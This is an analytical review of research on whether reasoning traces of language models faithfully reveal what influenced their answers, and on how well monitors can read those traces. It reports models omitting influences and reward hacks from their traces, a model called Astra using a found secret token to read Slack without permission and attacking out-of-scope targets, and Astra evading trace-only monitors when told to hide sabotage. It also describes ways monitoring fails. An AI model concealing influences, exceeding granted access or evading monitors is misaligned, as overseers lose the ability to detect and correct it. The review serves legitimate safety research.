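Much of the concern about reasoning models goes back to a 2025 study by Chen and others, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me*, they planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When this training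 led a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

The twelve open-weight models in *Lie to Me* answered 498 questions with similar hints, and most acknowledged them more often than those figures would suggest. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answers, almost twice the earlier rate. Young, who ran the tests, says this may be because the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, or the judge may have accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. A model's acknowledgement rate therefore means little unless readers also know how the hints were worded and what rules the judge followed.

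The models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency, by claiming that the model had given the same answer before, 35.5% of the time. They acknowledged a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, a tip about the grading system 77.7%, and a leaked answer key 79.4%. The models were thus more open about hints that involved breaking a rule than about social pressure, although Young had expected the subtler hints to go unreported most often. These results give some reassurance about using reasoning traces to detect cheating, but not flattery.

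The table gives results for six of the models. The last column is the effective cue influence rate, calculated here from the other two. It is approximate because the influence rates include a sixth hint, a reordering of the options, which the judge didn't assess.

| Model | Cue influence rate | Verbalisation rate | Effective cue influence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% | about 6% |
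| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | about 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | about 5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | about 14% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | about 16% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | about 14% |

Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest verbalisation rate of the twelve models, but it left about as many influences unreported as Qwen3.5-27B because it followed half as many hints. Model size explained almost none of the variation in verbalisation (R² = 0.07). QwQ and the larger OLMo model both have 32 billion parameters, but their verbalisation rates differ by almost 25 points.

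All these rates describe the thinking passage, which users may never see. A rougher keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking passages but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure for eleven models tested in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 20.7% of their responses mentioned a hint, ranging from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for a Qwen model with very few trials. The denominator includes every response to a question with a hint, whether or not the hint had any effect, so this isn't a verbalisation rate. In one example, a tag marked the wrong meaning of "GDP" as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right meaning without mentioning the tag, and this lowers its score even though its answer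 shows no sign of the tag's influence.

When asked afterwards, the models said 99.4% of the time that they had noticed the hint. Mehta infers that they had deliberately left it out, but concedes that the follow-up question may have prompted the admission. The hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it there even if the hint had played no part in the first answer.

The same study tested whether a prompt could make the models report hints more often. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100% in the main experiment and to between 85% and 90% in a later one with more kinds of hint. The instruction also seemed to produce false reports in 68.2% of questions without any hint. That figure is doubtful because Mehta identified reports by searching for words such as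 "hint" and "metadata", so a response stating that the question contained no hints would count as reporting one.

More troublingly, the instruction appeared to make the hints more influential. In a separate experiment, the share of responses that chose the hinted wrong answer rose from 29.5% to 53.2%, and accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. The conditions didn't use matched questions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a user who asks for openness in this way may get more reports of influence partly because the hints influence the model more.

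### Unfaithful traces without planted cues

Planted hints are artificial, and models might omit them from their traces only because the situation is strange. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using no hints. Fifteen models were asked pairs of ordinary questions that must have opposite answers, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. If a model answers "no" to both, at least one of its traces must support a false conclusion.

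In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, it reasoned correctly from their hemispheres and answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. It also answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. In one of those attempts, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible on its own, and a reader can see that the model changed its standards to reach the same answer only by comparing them.

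Occasional mistakes can also produce contradictions, so the researchers set three conditions before calling a pair unfaithful. They sampled ten responses to each question and required the model's accuracy on the two questions to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points across all questions of that type. Finally, it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

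By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the 4,834 pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful on 1.84% without a thinking passage and 0.04% (two pairs) with a short one. When allowed far more thinking, it was slightly less faithful than with the short passage, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer where it had previously declined to answer.

The 0.04% is consistent with the 25% verbalisation rate that Chen and others found for the same model, because the two figures measure different things. The 25% is a share of the responses that a hint had changed. The 0.04% is a share of all pairs, most of which may have involved no bias, and it counts only large effects of one kind of bias. Nobody knows how many influences of other kinds the model's traces left out.

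Changing the order of a question might also change which facts a model recalls, in which case the trace could accurately describe reasoning from wrong facts. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they found signs of the bias in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began, and cases where a model altered its facts for only one version of the question. They regard this evidence as preliminary. They also note that consistent answers wouldn't prove faithfulness, since a model can consistently leave out what influences its answers.

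In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues found a wider variety of omissions by editing ordinary prompts and measuring what changed. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason, without mentioning that the show was at the start of the list. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so its position mattered far more than its popularity.

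In another case, a user wanted an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. It planned the geopolitics in detail in its traces, but 27 of the 30 contained nothing about how to portray Wilson. When a fictional name replaced his, the model gave the peace-seeking description in only 3 responses. Its knowledge of the real man had apparently overridden the user's request. The traces contain no false reason, but a reader couldn't have predicted the result from them. The researchers chose both cases as illustrations, so the cases show that such omissions exist but not how common they are.

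### What watching deployed models can and can't reveal

In a cue experiment, the researcher knows at least one cause of the answer and can count the reasoning traces that omit it. Someone monitoring a deployed model sees only what it writes and does, so they can't count influences that don't show up there. But real use includes influences that nobody would think to plant, and monitoring it shows how often misbehaviour is detected in the tasks people actually give the model.

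OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a controlled test meant to resemble real use more closely. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, a coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had both models write a new one, and used another model to simulate the results of their actions. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's.

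In one flagged response, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. A laboratory test with multiple-choice questions would not produce a case like this. But the published account reports no tests that edit the prompt to find out what led Astra to do it, so readers can't check whether the trace gave the real reason.

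The fall from 73 flags to 34 is encouraging, but some of it could come from missed cases, because the monitor reads the trace along with the actions and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra's traces reveal less. For missed cases to explain the whole fall, the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches would have to be less than half as large for Astra as for Sol. That would be a big drop for a monitor that can also see the actions, so it seems likely that Astra does misbehave less, though how much less is uncertain.

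The models' awareness of being tested is another complication. Astra's traces showed such awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra after excluding tasks where either model's trace showed this awareness. But that check also depends on the traces, so it can't exclude tasks where a model recognised the test without mentioning it in the trace.

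The method of Karvonen and colleagues combines some advantages of both approaches. It starts from behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt to find a cause. It works only where an edit can isolate that cause. Each investigation costs one or two dollars, so the method is better suited to sampling a model's traffic than to checking all of it.

### Whether to rely on traces at all

The most influential case for monitoring traces is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It describes monitoring as an imperfect but valuable extra layer of safety. According to the paper, a trace may reveal misbehaviour either because the task is too hard for the model to do without writing its reasoning down, or merely because the model tends to write it down. The first is a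 firmer basis for monitoring, because a change in training can remove the tendency.

This distinction limits what the cue studies can show. A model can copy a professor's answer without any written working, so cue tests mostly measure the tendency. Low disclosure rates don't settle whether a model could plan a complicated sabotage without leaving evidence in its trace, since the trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

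The paper lists several ways in which developers could lose the benefit of readable traces. Heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes might cause traces to drift away from ordinary language. A grader that scores the traces could teach a model to make them look good. Even a grader that sees only the answers might do this, because the same weights produce the traces and the answers. New architectures could also let a model do more reasoning without writing anything. The paper asks developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version if later training had made the traces less informative.

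In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI similarly considers monitoring traces potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but shares the worry that changes in training or scale could undermine it.

Some interpretability researchers instead conclude from the same fragility that it would be better to invest in reading a model's internal states, which doesn't depend on what the model writes. A model does a great deal of computation before writing each word, and no trace could record it all. Developers also adopted written reasoning because it made models more capable, and they may give up its transparency if it conflicts with capability.

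Current tools for reading a model's activations don't yet explain its ordinary behaviour well. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. Giving it the output of three of these tools did not improve its predictions. The output usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The researchers checked for such statements in the output of only one tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, and found them for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Predictions were somewhat better when the transcript included a reasoning trace, although that comparison involved different models and questions.

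This result doesn't settle the dispute. Similar tools have helped researchers find hidden behaviours that others had put into a model by fine-tuning, and the experiment let the predictor read activations but not change them. Better tools may succeed, but current tools can't replace traces as a guide to why a model did something unremarkable in an ordinary conversation.

A third option is to train models to explain themselves after the fact. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to planted hints, which the training hadn't included. Open-ended explanations were less reliable. After training on these, Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, but also in 82% of those where it hadn't. A second model trained on the same prediction data predicted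 the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. So the training seems to have taught facts about the model's behaviour, and there was no sign that the model was consulting its own internal states.

### GPT-6 Astra

The loss of transparency that Korbak and colleagues warned about may have begun. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor and that auditors need methods beyond reading traces. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, but the company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its main product.

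In these tests, Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about Astra's behavior, such as whether a hint influenced it. The monitor sees either the trace, the actions and outputs, or all of these. OpenAI scores the monitor with the square of the G-mean, so missed cases and false alarms both lower the score. When the monitor saw only the trace, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, but it did better on Astra when it saw only the actions and outputs.

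Most of the decline came from short traces. Astra often wrote very little, and sometimes nothing, before it acted. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but not in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its traces gave what looked like independent reasons for them. This is close to the example of the professor.

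On the same health questions, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. In contrast, the open-weight models in *Lie to Me* made most of their mentions in the thinking passage and few in the answer. So a monitor that reads only one of the two texts can miss a disclosure in the other.

Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its trace. OpenAI gave models problems with instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and still answered the question correctly. Nishimura-Gasparian found in April 2026 that even a little ordinary fine-tuning on such instructions makes reasoning models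 follow them more often.

The mug example weakens the argument from need. OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that these tasks may be about ten times as long, measured by the time they take people. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. If a task requires written reasoning, the trace should still contain it, but fewer tasks now require written reasoning.

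The traces remain useful in some serious cases. In simulated hacking exercises run by the Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. In a set of runs chosen as likely to go wrong, Astra discussed what was in scope in every trace, and in some it identified an apparent reply from the user as an automated message. Anyone reading those traces would have had good warning. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, the model often evaded monitors given only the trace, but almost never evaded a specialised monitor given everything.

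OpenAI doesn't know why Astra gained so much control over its traces. The control increased during reinforcement learning, which would be easier to explain if graders had scored the traces. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there were "no significant direct CoT grading pressures", but this doesn't guarantee that no grader ever saw a trace. There is some reason for caution because, according to an earlier disclosure, graders accidentally read traces in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. OpenAI's statement about direct grading also doesn't cover possible indirect pressure on the traces from grading the answers.

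Others have focused on Astra's design. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), OpenAI used a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can compute more before it writes each token. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason without readable text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces.

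### What a failure proves and what a pass allows

Suppose a fine-tuned model reports the professor's influence in 90% of influenced responses after neutral examples, but only 40% after demonstrations that omit such influence. If both samples are large, the drop firmly shows that the model's transparency depends on its context, because the weights are the same in both conditions. A single trace that omits the influence wouldn't prove this, because the model already omits it 10% of the time after neutral examples. The drop wouldn't show that ordinary prompts have the same effect, or that the fine-tuning achieved nothing.

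Instructions, rather than demonstrations, can already change what Astra writes. The same weights produce a physics calculation in one context and a description of a mug in another. OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write much shorter traces. A similar notice had no significant effect in Mehta's experiment, so results from older models may not hold for newer ones.

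A pass supports a much weaker conclusion. Let *p* be the probability that a model fails to report an influence that changed its answer. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no silent case in *n* influenced responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If cues influence 300 of a model's responses and its reasoning mentions the cue every time, the upper bound on its rate of silent cases is about 1%, because a model with a higher rate would show at least one silent case in more than 95% of such tests. The bound is 9.5% with 30 influenced responses and 0.1% with 3,000. If cues change only a tenth of the answers, getting 300 influenced responses takes about 3,000 questions. No model in *Lie to Me* comes near the 1% bound. The best verbalisation rate, 89.9%,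 would mean about 30 silent cases in 300.

The calculation also assumes that the judge labels every silent trace correctly. If it mislabelled half of them as reports, the bound would double to 2%. Repeated answers to the same question could raise the bound further. If the 300 responses were ten answers to each of 30 questions, and the model always behaved the same way on a given question, the test would contain only 30 independent cases, and the bound would be 9.5%.

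Above all, the bound applies only to the mixture of cues and contexts in the test. Suppose one set of examples in 10,000 stops the model from mentioning the cue in its reasoning. A test that draws 300 sets at random has only a 3% chance of including that set, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section of its system card on 9 September, saying that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

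### Why agents are a harder case

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. Over that many steps, even a low rate of failing to report influences adds up. If 100 of an agent's decisions depend on an influence it should report, and it independently fails to report each one with a probability of 1%, there is a 63% chance that it leaves out at least one. A model that just passed the test with 300 responses could have a 1% failure rate.

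The steps aren't independent, because the agent's prompt fills with its own earlier output. If the system keeps earlier traces, each one can act as a demonstration for the next. By the belief-updating formula, a run of candid traces should make further candour more likely, and a few silent ones should make it less likely. An agent's early traces might therefore make it steadily more or less transparent as it works. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on transparency, but the models that learned to cheat after repeated failed attempts show how much such a history can change behaviour.

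Agents also read text written by other people and programs, such as web pages, emails and error messages. Developers already defend against hidden commands in this material. In OpenAI's automated tests, the rate at which models resisted them rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A log of another agent's work could also demonstrate silence without containing a command, if the reasoning in it happens to omit what influenced it. A filter looking for suspicious instructions would have no obvious reason to remove such a log.

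A developer can protect a model's weights more easily than its context. Each version of a model has one set of weights, and the developer can test it before release, restrict access to it and keep it unchanged. OpenAI, for example, encrypts saved versions of Astra. The context changes with each use, and much of it may come from strangers after testing has ended. This gives fine-tuning a practical advantage over demonstrations, which sit in the same prompt as any contrary examples and can disappear when the system shortens a long conversation. But securing the weights only preserves what training put there, and contrary examples in the context can still affect how the model behaves.

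Developers can limit the context's length, delete old traces or repeat honest demonstrations shortly before an important decision. But an agent may need the removed material to finish its task, and investigators may need it to understand what went wrong. To test whether these measures work, developers could save the contexts of real agents after 5, 50 and 500 steps, plant the same cue in each, and compare the verbalisation rates.
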